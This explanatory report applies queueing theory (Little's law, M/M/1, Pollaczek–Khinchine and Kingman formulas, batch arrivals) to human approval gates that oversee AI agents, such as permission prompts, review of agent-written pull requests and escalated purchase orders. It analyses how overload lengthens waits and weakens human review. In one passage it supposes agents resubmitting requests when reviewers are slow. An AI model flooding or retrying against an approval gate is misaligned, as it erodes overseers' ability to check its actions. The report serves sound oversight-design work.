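# Queueing models of human approval gates in AI workflows

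## What is a human approval gate, and why does it form a queue?

A human approval gate is a point in a workflow where an AI system's action or output waits until a person approves or rejects it. These gates matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps (running commands, editing files, placing orders) with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the logic that the large agent platforms share, in which an agent must be able to pause before a consequential action, show a person structured information, and resume only on an explicit, recorded decision. OpenAI's Operator agent, for example, needs the user's confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers plain confirmation and an option that lets the person change the details of the action before it goes ahead.

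Approval requests can pile up because a person can examine only one at a time, and software can produce them much faster than people can read them. Microsoft argued in a response to a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

When a request arrives while the reviewer is still busy with another, it has to wait, and the waiting requests form a queue. Queueing theory is the mathematical study of queues. It goes back to the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang, who modelled calls coming in to the Copenhagen telephone exchange in the early twentieth century, and engineers have since used it to design factories, hospitals and computer networks. Its models have "customers", who arrive needing a service, and "servers", who provide it. At an approval gate, the requests are the customers and the human reviewers are the servers.

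### Three gates and their parts

The smallest gate is the permission prompt of a coding agent. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation describes the prompt in its agent, Claude Code. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops to ask before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The prompt for a shell command shows the command and its purpose. The user can allow the command once, allow it and all later commands of the same pattern, or refuse it. If the user refuses and types a reason, the agent receives the reason and carries on, but a refusal without a reason in the main conversation ends the agent's turn.

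According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a developer faces dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. Most users no longer start with the human prompt. By November 2026, the default for interactive sessions was auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the actions instead. Users can still choose manual mode, and Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the stakes are high, as with changes to production infrastructure.

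A larger gate comes at the end of the agent's work. Programmers propose a change to shared code as a "pull request" (PR), which a colleague reads before it joins the main version. Agents now write many of these. According to Anthropic, agents at Adobe build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries and hand engineers finished pull requests. At Nuro, research agents run overnight and leave pull requests for the morning, so a whole night's requests can be waiting when the first reviewer starts work.

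In the third kind of gate, an AI system handles routine cases and escalates the rest to a person, such as a suspicious payment, a borderline post or an unusual customer complaint. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building rules into the software around an agent, describes a compliance case in which an agent tries to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more. The system holds the order for up to 600 seconds while a procurement manager approves, denies or modifies it, and denies the order if nobody answers in time.

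All three have the same parts, though the parts look rather different from gate to gate.

| Part of the queue | Permission prompt | Review of AI-written code | Escalated case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One command, edit or network access | One pull request | One order, payment, post or complaint |
| What sets the arrivals | How often the agent tries something its rules do not already allow | How many changes agents and programmers finish | The escalation rule, such as the €50,000 threshold |
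| Review time | Reading a command and answering | Reading the change and judging whether it is sound | Looking into the case and ruling on it |
| Reviewers | Usually one, the developer running the session | The engineers who know that part of the code | A team of specialists |
| Order of service | As the prompts appear | The reviewer's choice, often oldest or easiest first | Order of entry or urgency, sometimes with a deadline |

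The second row matters because at many gates someone chooses the arrival rate, whether or not they think of it that way. For AI systems that abstain when they are unsure, *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the arrival rate at the human queue as the rate of all decisions multiplied by the share on which the system abstains. If there are 200 decisions an hour and the system abstains on 3% of them, 6 an hour reach a person. A more cautious setting that abstains on 6% doubles the reviewers' load, even though the total number of decisions stays the same.

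### Half an hour at the standard gate

In this report, the "standard gate" has one reviewer, who takes 6 minutes per request on average and so can clear 10 an hour. Suppose three requests arrive, at 9:00, 9:02 and 9:10, and each review takes exactly 6 minutes.

The reviewer starts on the first request at once and finishes at 9:06. The second request waits 4 minutes and is done at 9:12, and the third waits 2 minutes and is done at 9:18. Nothing else arrives before 9:30. Two of the three requests had to wait, even though the reviewer worked for only 18 of the 30 minutes. A queue forms whenever a request arrives before the previous one is finished, even if the reviewer is not overworked.

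The half hour supplies a value for each of the quantities that queueing models use.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | In the half hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate | λ | Average number of requests that reach the gate per hour | 6 an hour |
| Review time | 1/μ on average | Time one request occupies a reviewer, without any wait before it | 6 minutes |
| Capacity | μ for one reviewer, cμ for c reviewers | Requests per hour that the reviewers could clear if never idle | 10 an hour |
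| Utilization | ρ | Arrival rate divided by capacity | 0.6 |
| Waiting time | Wq | Time from a request's arrival until a reviewer starts on it | 2 minutes on average |
| Time at the gate | W | Waiting time plus review time | 8 minutes on average |
| Backlog | L | Requests at the gate, waiting or under review | 0.8 on average |
| Throughput | none | Requests that leave per hour | 6 an hour |

Capacity and throughput differ here. The reviewer could clear 10 requests an hour but cleared them at a rate of 6 an hour because no more had arrived. If each review had taken 3 minutes, the requests would have left sooner, but throughput over the half hour would still have been 6 an hour.

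A staff list can overstate a gate's capacity. Begeman (2026) points out in *The optimal number of unreviewed PRs is not zero* that code review capacity depends on the time reviewers have left after their own work, which may be a handful of hours a week. If the standard gate's reviewer can spare 2 hours a day, the gate clears 20 requests a day.

### Little's law

In 1961 the operations researcher John Little published a proof of a formula that ties three of these quantities together:

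L = λW

The average backlog equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a request spends at the gate, a result known as Little's law. Little (2011) proves it in a few lines in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* by counting the same quantity in two ways.

A request-minute is one request spending one minute at the gate. In the half hour above, the three requests spent 6, 10 and 8 minutes at the gate, for a total of 24 request-minutes. We can also get this total by multiplying the number of requests at the gate by the minutes in each interval, then adding the results. One request was at the gate from 9:00 to 9:02, two until 9:06, one until 9:10, two until 9:12 and one until 9:18, which gives 2 + 8 + 4 + 4 + 6 = 24.

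If A is this total, T is the length of the period, and N is the number of requests, then the average backlog is L = A/T, the average time at the gate is W = A/N, and the arrival rate is λ = N/T. Multiplying λ by W cancels N and leaves A/T, so L = λW. In the example, 3 requests in 30 minutes times 8 minutes each gives 0.8, the same as 24 divided by 30. Little also gives a physical reason. While a request is in line, it adds to the count and accumulates waiting time.

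The argument makes no assumption about whether requests arrive steadily or in clumps, how long reviews take, or in what order the reviewer works. Taking the newest request first, for example, would change who waits, but the law would still hold. The law is exact for any period that starts and ends with the gate empty. For the long run, it only requires that the average arrival rate and the average time at the gate settle to finite values. The average backlog then settles to their product.

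Little's law also applies to any part of the gate. The average number of requests waiting is λWq, here 0.1 a minute times 2 minutes, or 0.2. The average number under review is λ times the review time, or 0.6. This second figure is the utilization, which is why the ratio of arrivals to capacity is also the share of time that a single reviewer is busy. The law holds for any one class of request too, so a team can calculate figures for security fixes separately from those for routine updates.

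Begeman gives an example for a software team. If 9 pull requests arrive a day and each stays open for 2 days, the team has 18 open at any time. It is often more useful to do the calculation in reverse, because open and new pull requests are easy to count, while finding the time each spends in review means searching the records. A team that usually has 18 open and 9 new a day can conclude that a change takes 2 days to get through review. The units have to match, so 9 per working day gives an answer in working days.

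When the measurement period is short, W can be well below the real wait. Little proves a version of the law for a period that begins and ends with requests still open, but that version counts requests already open at the start as arrivals, and W includes only time spent inside the period. With 18 pull requests open at any time, a 5-day week includes 18 old ones and 45 new ones, 63 in all, and they accumulate 18 × 5 = 90 request-days. Dividing gives about 1.4 days each, although every change takes 2. Over 100 days the same calculation gives 1.96. The algebra is right in both cases, but the 5-day average is lower because more of the requests do part of their waiting before the period starts or after it ends.

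### What the law cannot do

Little's law relates the arrival rate, the average time at the gate and the average number of open items, so two of these are needed to calculate the third. The arrival rate alone does not determine the time at the gate. Nine pull requests a day could mean half a day in review with 4 or 5 open, or 4 days in review with 36 open.

Little's law alone can't tell a manager what more agents will do to the queue. Little says that with the law "we are in the measurement business, not the forecasting business". Suppose arrivals rise from 9 a day to 12. The extra load is likely to change the time at the gate, so multiplying 12 by the 2 days measured under the old load, which gives 24 open requests, may give the wrong answer.

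Little illustrates his formula with a load test of an Intel server in November 2010. The testers raised the rate of requests step by step and measured the response time. Little multiplied the two to get the number of requests in process at each step, which would have been tedious to measure directly. At about 18 requests a second, the server could no longer keep up and response times rose sharply. The formula still gave the correct number of requests in process, but it could not have predicted the rate at which the server would become overloaded.

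Forecasting W requires a model of how arrivals and review times vary. The simplest such model has one server and gives W = 1/(μ − λ), as the tutorial *Queue Nonlinearity* explains.

### When requests outrun the reviewers

If requests keep arriving faster than the reviewers can clear them, the backlog grows every hour by the difference between the arrival rate and the reviewers' capacity, λ − cμ. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, call a queue stable if the number of tasks awaiting service does not grow without bound, so a gate above capacity is unstable by their definition.

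Suppose 12 requests an hour reach the standard gate during an 8-hour day. The reviewer, working without breaks, clears 80 of the day's 96 requests, leaving 16. The last request to arrive has about 96 minutes of reviewing ahead of it. After five such days, the backlog is 80 requests, a full day's work. Throughput stays at 10 an hour, and would stay there even if 30 requests arrived each hour, because requests beyond the gate's capacity only add to the backlog.

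Only the spare capacity, cμ − λ, reduces the backlog, because new requests keep arriving while the reviewer works through the old ones. If arrivals fall to 8 an hour on the second day, 20% below capacity, the reviewer reduces the backlog by 2 an hour and needs the entire 8-hour day to clear the 16 requests left from the first day, when arrivals were 20% above capacity.

| Arrivals per hour after the overload | Spare capacity per hour | Working time to clear 16 requests |
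|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 5 | 5 | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| 8 | 2 | 8 hours |
| 9 | 1 | 16 hours |
| 10 | 0 | Never |

These figures are based on a smooth flow of requests, which is good enough for a large backlog. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a design for institutions that must review AI output, calculates the backlog period by period. The new backlog is the old backlog plus the work that arrived minus that period's capacity, or zero if the result is negative. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses the same rule in a simulation of mixed teams, where agents escalate problems to people and unsolved problems carry over from one sprint (a short, fixed period of work) to the next.

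The rule includes "or zero" because a backlog also builds up at a gate that runs exactly at capacity. Suppose 6 requests reach the standard gate in one hour and 14 in the next, an average of 10 an hour, which is exactly what the reviewer can handle. The reviewer runs out of work in the first hour but can't save the idle time for later, so 4 requests are left over at the end of the second. With irregular arrivals this keeps happening, and without spare capacity to clear the leftovers, the backlog never settles at a stable level. Queueing models therefore require utilization to be strictly below 1. At the gate with 12 arrivals an hour, a second reviewer would raise capacity to 20 an hour and lower utilization to 0.6, which would stop the backlog from growing.

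No real backlog grows forever, and it is better to know in advance what will limit it. In the *SARC* purchasing example, the 600-second limit causes excess orders to be refused. *Flow-by-Flow* admits only as many submissions to review as the reviewers have hours for, and provides another route for the rest that depends on identity checks. If more submissions take that route than the checkers can handle, a second queue forms there.

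### An old theory in a new place

Engineers treated human supervisors as servers in a queue well before there were AI agents whose actions needed approval. Savla and Frazzoli did so in 2009 with operators of uncrewed aircraft in mind. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) modeled how many remote supervisors a fleet of driverless cars would need. It used the M/M/k model, in which customers arrive at random, service times follow an exponential distribution, and k servers share the work. It allowed no waiting, because a car merging onto a motorway cannot pause until a supervisor is free. An approval gate, by contrast, can hold an action back.

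Researchers have applied queueing theory to human review of AI decisions in content moderation. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is 4 million posts per reviewer per month, so an AI system has to decide which few a person will see. Earlier research on "learning to defer", the question of when an AI system should hand a decision to a human, assigned a fixed penalty to each hand-over and assumed that the human answered immediately. Lykouris and Weng instead model posts as waiting in a queue for review, and to their knowledge they were the first in that field to consider limited human capacity. According to *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024), platforms tend to assign posts to moderators at random to keep workloads fair, which gives each moderator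 a separate single-server queue.

Most of the rest dates from 2026. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) modelled fraud analysts and radiologists as a fixed team with a finite service rate, so every case that joins the queue delays the cases behind it. In May, *SARC* treated escalations to several operators in a similar way, and *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applied queueing theory to teams that check AI drafts and repair the errors they miss. The simulation of software teams appeared in October.

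Nearly all of this work is theory and simulation, and much of it borrows models that assume a server works at the same speed all day. That assumption suits a telephone line, but it is less clear that it suits a person who has been approving shell commands for hours. In the 2009 paper on aircraft operators, the operator's speed already depended on how busy the operator had recently been.

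## Why do waits climb so steeply as reviewers near full use?

The simplest model that can forecast a wait makes two assumptions. The first is that requests arrive at random, so the chance that one arrives in the next minute is always the same, whatever happened earlier. The second is that review times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that the reviewer finishes in the next minute is also always the same, however long the review has already taken. Under this distribution, most reviews are short and a few are very long. If reviews average 6 minutes, 63% finish within 6 minutes and 5% take more than 18.

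Queueing theorists call this model the M/M/1 queue. Each M stands for "memoryless", and the 1 for the single reviewer, who takes requests in order of arrival.

### The average wait in four steps

A new request must wait until the reviewer has finished everything ahead of it. When arrivals are random, the average backlog ahead of a new request equals the average backlog over time, L. With other arrival patterns, the two can differ. If requests came exactly 12 minutes apart and each took exactly 6 minutes, the reviewer would be free whenever one arrived, despite being busy half the time.

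Each request ahead needs 1/μ of the reviewer's time on average. This includes the one already under review, because a memoryless review that has lasted 10 minutes still has 6 minutes to go on average. The average wait is therefore

Wq = L/μ

Time at the gate is the wait plus the review, so Little's law gives L = λ(Wq + 1/μ). Putting this into the first equation, and writing ρ for λ/μ, we get

Wq = ρWq + ρ/μ

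Moving ρWq to the left and dividing by 1 − ρ leaves

Wq = ρ/(μ(1 − ρ)) = ρ/(μ − λ)

With 9 requests an hour at the standard gate, ρ is 0.9 and μ − λ is 1, so the average wait is 0.9 hours, or 54 minutes. A new request finds 9 others at the gate on average, and 9 reviews of 6 minutes take 54 minutes.

| Utilization | Requests per hour | Reviewer's idle time per hour | Average wait | Average backlog |
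|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 80% | 8 | 12 minutes | 24 minutes | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 6 minutes | 54 minutes | 9 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 3 minutes | 114 minutes | 19 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 36 seconds | 594 minutes | 99 |

Raising utilization from 95% to 99% gets 0.4 more requests reviewed per hour but adds 8 hours to the average wait. Going from 80% to 90% adds 5 requests to the average backlog, more than the entire increase from 0 to 80%, yet *Queue Nonlinearity* warns that managers tend to think of 90% as only a little worse than 80%.

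### Idle minutes do not keep

Waits climb steeply because reviewers cannot save idle time for later. *Time-Varying Queues* (Whitt, 2018), a survey of queues whose arrival rate changes, uses the question "What have you done for us lately?" to sum up the right attitude to service capacity.

When requests arrive in a cluster, the reviewer can clear the backlog only in spare time. Suppose three more requests than usual arrive and add 18 minutes of work. At 50% utilization, the reviewer has 30 spare minutes an hour and catches up in 36 minutes. At 90%, the reviewer has 6 spare minutes an hour and needs 3 hours to catch up, and at 95% it takes 6 hours. Requests that arrive in the meantime join a longer queue than usual, and another cluster may well arrive before the first has cleared. Halving the spare time therefore roughly doubles the average wait.

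Because waits climb so steeply, a small change in the escalation rule can also lengthen them considerably. If a slightly more cautious rule sends 9 requests an hour to the standard gate instead of 8, the reviewer has an eighth more work and the average wait more than doubles. *SARC* concludes that nobody can set such a rule independently of the gate's staffing.

The right ceiling on utilization depends on how long a review takes. *Queue Nonlinearity* recommends staying below 80–85% wherever quick answers matter, but the wait formula has no threshold in that range. Measured in review times, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 4 reviews at 80% utilization and 19 at 95%. If a permission prompt takes 30 seconds to read, the wait is 2 minutes at 80% and less than 10 minutes at 95%. If a pull request takes an hour, the wait at 80% is 4 hours. It makes more sense to start with the longest average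 wait the team can accept, w, and solve for utilization, which gives ρ = μw/(1 + μw). At the standard gate, an average wait of 12 minutes allows 67% utilization.

### The long waits behind the average

The averages in the table understate the problem, because waits at the same gate vary widely with the backlog. Over a long period, the backlog rises from 4 requests to 5 about as often as it falls from 5 to 4, and the same is true of any two neighboring levels. Since rises happen at rate λ and falls at rate μ, each level is ρ times as common as the one below it. At 50% utilization, each level is half as common as the one below it, and the backlog is 10 or more about 0.1% of the time. At 90%, each level is nine-tenths as common, and the backlog is 10 or more 35% of the time.

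Combining these frequencies with the exponential review times gives the share of requests that wait longer than a time t:

P(Wq > t) = ρ·exp(−(μ − λ)t)

The ρ in front is the chance that the reviewer is busy and a request has to wait. Because of the exponential term, the share of requests still waiting falls to about 37% of its previous value every 1/(μ − λ) hours. That interval is 12 minutes at 50% utilization and an hour at 90%.

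| Utilization | Wait over 10 minutes | Wait over 1 hour | One request in 20 waits longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 0.3% | 28 minutes |
| 80% | 57% | 11% | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 90% | 76% | 33% | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| 95% | 87% | 58% | 5 hours 53 minutes |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 30 hours |

The tail matters most at gates with a deadline. *SARC* treats escalation as too slow when the average wait exceeds the time within which people can still easily undo the action. That test is lenient. With a 10-minute limit, as in its purchasing example, the standard gate at 50% utilization passes with an average wait of 6 minutes, yet by the formula more than a fifth of requests are still waiting when the limit runs out. The real share would be somewhat smaller, because refused requests leave the queue and shorten the wait for those behind them. A team that cares about refusals should still look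 at the tail rather than the average.

### Slow recovery

A gate with little spare capacity takes longer to clear a surge of a given size, and its ordinary surges are also bigger. The standard deviation of the backlog, which measures how far the backlog typically is from its average, is √ρ/(1 − ρ), or 1.4 requests at 50% utilization, 4.5 at 80% and 9.5 at 90%. The size of a typical surge and the time needed to clear each request in it both grow roughly as 1/(1 − ρ), so the recovery time grows roughly as 1/(1 − ρ)². The standard gate takes 17 minutes to clear a surge of one standard deviation at 50% utilization, a little over 2 hours at 80%, and 9.5 hours at 90%.

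*Stochastic Properties of Waiting Lines* derives the same growth rate for the M/M/1 queue, and describes the slow return to normal as often more harmful than the longer line. *Relaxation times for queueing systems* (Blanc and van Doorn, 1984) gives an exact "relaxation time" of 1/(√μ − √λ)², which measures how fast the effect of the starting backlog fades. For the standard gate, it is 1.2 hours at 50% utilization, 9 hours at 80%, 38 hours at 90% and 156 hours (almost four working weeks) at 95%.

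These times are conservative estimates. *An Empirical Investigation of the Transient Behavior of Stationary Queueing Systems* tracks the average queue through time by solving the model's equations numerically. After an initial period, the average approaches its long-run value roughly exponentially, wherever it started. Blanc and van Doorn point out that an extra factor speeds up this approach in the M/M/1 queue, so the relaxation time overstates how long the queue takes to settle.

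Limiting the backlog makes recovery much faster. Suppose the standard gate, at 90% utilization, turns requests away whenever 10 are already there. Blanc and van Doorn's formula for a queue with limited room then gives a relaxation time of about 1.3 hours instead of 38, but the gate turns away about 1 request in 20.

Slow recovery makes short observations unreliable. Requests that arrive close together meet nearly the same queue, so the waits of 70 requests on one day are far from 70 independent measurements. *Monte Carlo Estimation of the Mean Queue Size* shows that, near full use, the simulation run needed to estimate the average queue with a given relative precision also grows as 1/(1 − ρ)². Simulating a gate at 95% utilization therefore takes a run four times as long as at 90%. A manager working from real records has the same difficulty. At 90% utilization, about half of the reviewer's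 unbroken stretches of work end within 6 minutes, while 1 in 20 lasts more than 4 hours. A manager who watches the gate for an afternoon will probably see none of the long stretches, or may see one and conclude that the gate is overloaded.

*Untold Horrors of the Waiting Room* cautions against describing a queue by its long-run distribution alone, since queues with the same distribution can fluctuate in different ways. It suggests also looking at how long the queue takes to get from one level to another. For an approval gate, that could mean recording how many hours a backlog of 20 takes to fall back to 5.

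### How much depends on the assumptions

Real review times are unlikely to be exactly exponential, but the steep climb does not depend on that assumption. Bartolucci and Vivo use a formula that holds for any distribution of review times as long as arrivals are random. It contains the same factor, ρ/(1 − ρ), multiplied by a separate term for how much review times vary. If every review at the standard gate took exactly 6 minutes, all the average waits in the first table would halve, to 27 minutes at 90% utilization and 57 at 95%, but they would still rise in the same proportions. *SARC*'s formula for several operators also has the spare capacity, cμ − λ, in the denominator.

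The exact formula changes when arrivals are not perfectly random, but waits still grow without limit as utilization approaches 1 in almost any queue with some irregularity. The exception is a gate where requests arrive at fixed intervals and every review takes the same time.

The tail formula is less robust. *On the transition from heavy traffic to heavy tails* (2010) compares two standard approximations for long waits. Close to full use, the share of waits longer than t typically falls off exponentially, as in the M/M/1 queue. But if review times have a heavy tail, meaning extremely long reviews are rare but not negligible, the longest waits follow a power law, which falls off much more slowly. A gate where most requests take minutes and an occasional one takes days could therefore produce far more extreme waits than the second table shows.

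Reviewers, unlike machines, take breaks, attend meetings and do other work. This lowers their capacity, as Begeman noted of code review, but does not change the shape of the curve. Whitt calculates capacity over a period by multiplying the number of servers on duty in each hour by their speed and adding up the results, so an hour that a reviewer spends in a meeting adds nothing. Bartolucci and Vivo similarly define capacity as that of the scarce people who can do the review, not as headcount or total working hours.

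Overestimating a reviewer's available time can make the predicted wait far too short. Suppose the standard gate's reviewer spends 2 hours of each 8-hour day on other things, and 54 requests arrive a day. Based on the staff rota, capacity is 80 requests a day, utilization is 67.5% and the average wait should be about 12 minutes. Actual capacity is 60 a day, which puts utilization at 90%. The average wait is then about 72 minutes if the interruptions are short and spread through the day, and longer if the reviewer is away for 2 hours at a stretch.

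Staying late challenges the figures in the tables more seriously, because they assume that unfinished work carries over indefinitely. If the reviewer clears the queue every evening, the backlog doesn't have time to reach its long-run level at very high utilization. For an 8-hour day that starts with an empty queue, an approximation for heavily used queues gives an average wait of roughly 25 minutes at 90% utilization, instead of 54, and under 40 minutes at 99%, instead of 594. To keep waits this short, the reviewer has to work on after arrivals stop each evening, for an average of a little over half an hour at 90% utilization and nearly an hour at 99%.

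## What do bursts of requests and uneven review times add?

Under the M/M/1 model, which assumes random arrivals and exponential review times, the standard gate has an average wait of 24 minutes at 80% utilization. If either assumption is wrong, the wait can be several times longer.

### Uneven reviews

Leave the arrivals random for now, and let the review times follow any distribution. A new request has to wait for whatever is left of the current review, and then for the reviews of all the requests in line ahead of it. *The M/G/1 system*, a textbook chapter on production systems, turns this into a formula. The reviewer is busy with probability ρ, and the current review then has R left to run on average. By Little's law, λWq requests are in line, and each needs 1/μ of the reviewer's time. This gives

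Wq = ρR + ρWq, so Wq = ρR/(1 − ρ)

The unevenness comes in through R. If every review took 6 minutes, a request that found the reviewer busy would arrive halfway through on average, and R would be 3 minutes. When some reviews are long, a request is more likely to arrive during one of those, because they take up more of the day. The result is R = (1 + cs²)/2 × 1/μ, where cs² is the squared coefficient of variation of the review times, their variance divided by the square of their mean. Substituting this gives the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s:

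Wq = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + cs²)/2 × 1/μ

The first factor is the congestion term from the M/M/1 model. The middle factor measures how uneven review times are. It is 1/2 when all reviews take the same time and 1 when review times follow an exponential distribution, and it has no upper limit. The last factor is the mean review time, so if all reviews took twice as long at the same utilization, the wait would double.

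Suppose nine requests in ten take the standard gate's reviewer 2 minutes, and the tenth takes 42. The mean is still 6 minutes, but the variance is 144, so cs² is 144/36 = 4. The long reviews take up 70% of the reviewer's working time, so a request that finds the reviewer busy has usually arrived during a long review, and R is 15 minutes.

| Review times (mean 6 minutes) | cs² | Left of current review | Wait at 50% | Wait at 80% | Wait at 90% |
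|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 minutes | 0 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 12 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Exponential | 1 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 24 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Nine in ten take 2 minutes, one takes 42 | 4 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 135 minutes |

At 80% utilization the wait rises from 24 minutes to 60, although the reviewer has no more work than before. Arrivals would have to fall from 8 an hour to about 6 to bring the wait back to 24 minutes. Short requests are delayed most relative to their review time, and a 2-minute request now spends 62 minutes at the gate on average.

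Small samples can easily underestimate cs². Bartolucci and Vivo call the variability of human time per AI-assisted task (including rework, in their model) the hardest of their quantities to estimate, because it depends on rare long cases. A manager who times 20 reviews at this gate has a 12% chance of seeing no 42-minute case. A manager who sees none would conclude that every review takes 2 minutes and, with 8 requests an hour, would forecast an average wait of about 22 seconds.

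### Uneven arrivals

In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation that allows the arrivals to vary as well:

Wq ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (ca² + cs²)/2 × 1/μ

The new term, ca², is the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals. It is 0 if requests come at fixed intervals, 1 if they come at random, and above 1 if they come in clusters with long pauses between them. When it is 1, the formula becomes Pollaczek–Khinchine again.

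Uneven arrivals and uneven reviews have the same effect in this formula. Raising either ca² or cs² by 1 adds 3 minutes to the standard gate's average wait at 50% utilization, 12 minutes at 80% and 57 minutes at 95%. If the gate with the 2-minute and 42-minute reviews also had a ca² of 4, its average wait at 80% utilization would be 96 minutes. Unevenness doesn't change how many requests the reviewer can clear, so it doesn't push a gate over capacity.

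Kingman's approximation becomes exact as utilization approaches 1, and Bartolucci and Vivo consider it reasonably accurate at moderate utilization too. They expect real workflows to have a ca² above 1, because work bunches up around deadlines, shift changes and product releases. They recommend measuring ca² from arrival data.

### Requests in batches

An exact answer is available when agents submit requests in batches of a fixed size b, the batches arrive at random, and review times are exponential. Myers, in *CS 547 Lecture 25*, follows one request from such a batch. It waits for the L requests already at the gate, and for the members of its own batch that go first, of which there are (b − 1)/2 on average. Then comes its own review. Adding these up gives

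W = L/μ + (b − 1)/2 × 1/μ + 1/μ

Little's law says that L = λW, where λ counts individual requests. Solving for W gives

W = (b + 1)/2 × 1/(μ − λ)

This is the M/M/1 time at the gate multiplied by (b + 1)/2. At 80% utilization, a request that comes alone spends 30 minutes at the standard gate. If the same 8 requests an hour come in batches of 8, one batch an hour on average, each request spends an average of 135 minutes there. Of the extra 105 minutes, 21 come from waiting behind members of the same batch, and 84 come from the longer backlog that earlier batches leave.

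Requests spend longer at the gate on average when batches vary in size, even if the average batch size stays the same. *The M/G/1 system* gives a formula for any mix of sizes. If half the batches contain one request and half contain 15, the average batch is still 8, but the average time at the gate rises to 227 minutes. The small batches do little to lower this average because 15 of every 16 requests belong to a large batch.

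### Do agents' requests cluster?

Approval requests are likely to arrive in bursts. One event, such as a failed build, can set off many agents at once. An agent can launch several sub-agents, which then need approval at about the same time. Agents whose requests time out or are refused may retry together.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of the gaps between approval requests at human gates. The nearest evidence is on calls to AI models by agents and other software. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6.1 billion calls to more than 9,000 models on one platform. For most models, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between calls was above 1, so the calls were burstier than random arrivals. Many of these models also had sustained busy and quiet periods.

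Shared triggers clearly affect activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its agents fetch and follow the same instruction file every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that comments peaked at 2.2 million in a day in early February 2026. A week later, comments had dropped below 10,000 a day, while new posts had risen to almost 149,000. The researchers trace both swings to changes in the instructions.

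Coding agents seem to depend less on shared triggers. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected 635,886 sessions of agents working on public GitHub projects. Failed automated workflows started 1.9% of the sessions, and security, quality or coverage alerts started another 0.3%. People started most of the rest by commenting on a pull request, assigning an issue or typing a prompt.

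The evidence on parallel launches is mixed. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that split work among sub-agents. But *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 11.7 million model calls on a general-purpose agent platform and found that only 0.225% of pairs of calls branching from the same point overlapped in time. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts about 11 tool calls in 8 steps for each user request, so most steps involve a single call.

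These results matter less to a human reviewer than to a computer. In the data from Zheng and colleagues, the median time between the starts of successive calls in an automated loop was about 8 seconds. At that pace, an agent makes ten calls in under a minute and a half. If all ten needed approval, a reviewer who takes 6 minutes over each would in effect receive them as a batch. A blocking gate prevents this for a single agent by stopping it at its first request, but several agents together can still produce such a burst.

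Retries could do the most harm, because they would come when the gate is already slow. Wang and colleagues note that an agent treats a model call as failed if the response takes too long. If an agent treated a slow reviewer the same way and resubmitted its request, it would add to the backlog that caused the delay.

### When the order of the gaps matters

Kingman's formula uses the sizes of the gaps between requests but ignores their order. That works if each gap is independent of the ones before it, but Nixon and colleagues found persistent busy periods, which suggest that the gaps often aren't independent.

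Suppose the standard gate receives 12 requests an hour in one 40-hour week and 4 an hour in the next, with random arrivals within each week. The average is 8 an hour, and the gaps between requests have a ca² of about 1.7. With exponential reviews, Kingman's formula gives an average wait of 32 minutes, whether the busy spells last an hour or a month. But with week-long spells, the backlog reaches 80 requests by the end of the busy week, as in the earlier overload example. The average wait over the two weeks is 200 minutes of working time, even if we ignore random variation within each week.

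A better measure here is the index of dispersion for counts. Whitt and You (2020), in *A Robust Queueing Network Analyzer Based on Indices of Dispersion*, define it as

I(t) = Var(A(t))/E[A(t)]

where A(t) is the number of requests that arrive in a period of length t. For random arrivals the index is 1 whatever the period. At the gate with busy and quiet weeks it is 3 when we count requests by the hour, 17 by the day and 81 by the week. A team can calculate it from arrival times alone. If the gaps are independent, the index settles at ca² over long periods, and the two measures agree.

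Gap variance can also overstate how much bursts lengthen waits. For fixed batches of 8, ca² is 15, and Kingman's formula gives an average wait of 192 minutes at 80% utilization, while the exact figure is 129. Exactly seven gaps of zero follow each long gap, and this regularity makes the daily count of requests steadier than ca² implies. The long-run index of dispersion is 8. Using it in place of ca² gives 108 minutes, which is closer to the exact figure, and the match improves near full utilization. At 95% utilization, the index gives 513 minutes and ca² gives 912, while the exact figure is 534.

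The period that matters depends on utilization. *Robust Queueing for Single-Server Queues with Abandonment* (2026) starts from an identity for the amount of reviewing still to be done. This amount equals the largest value, over all periods ending now, of the reviewing time that arrived during the period minus the period's length. A gate near full use recovers slowly, so a surge from several days ago may still affect today's wait. Whitt and You's method for estimating the average amount of outstanding work therefore uses the index over all periods instead of a single number.

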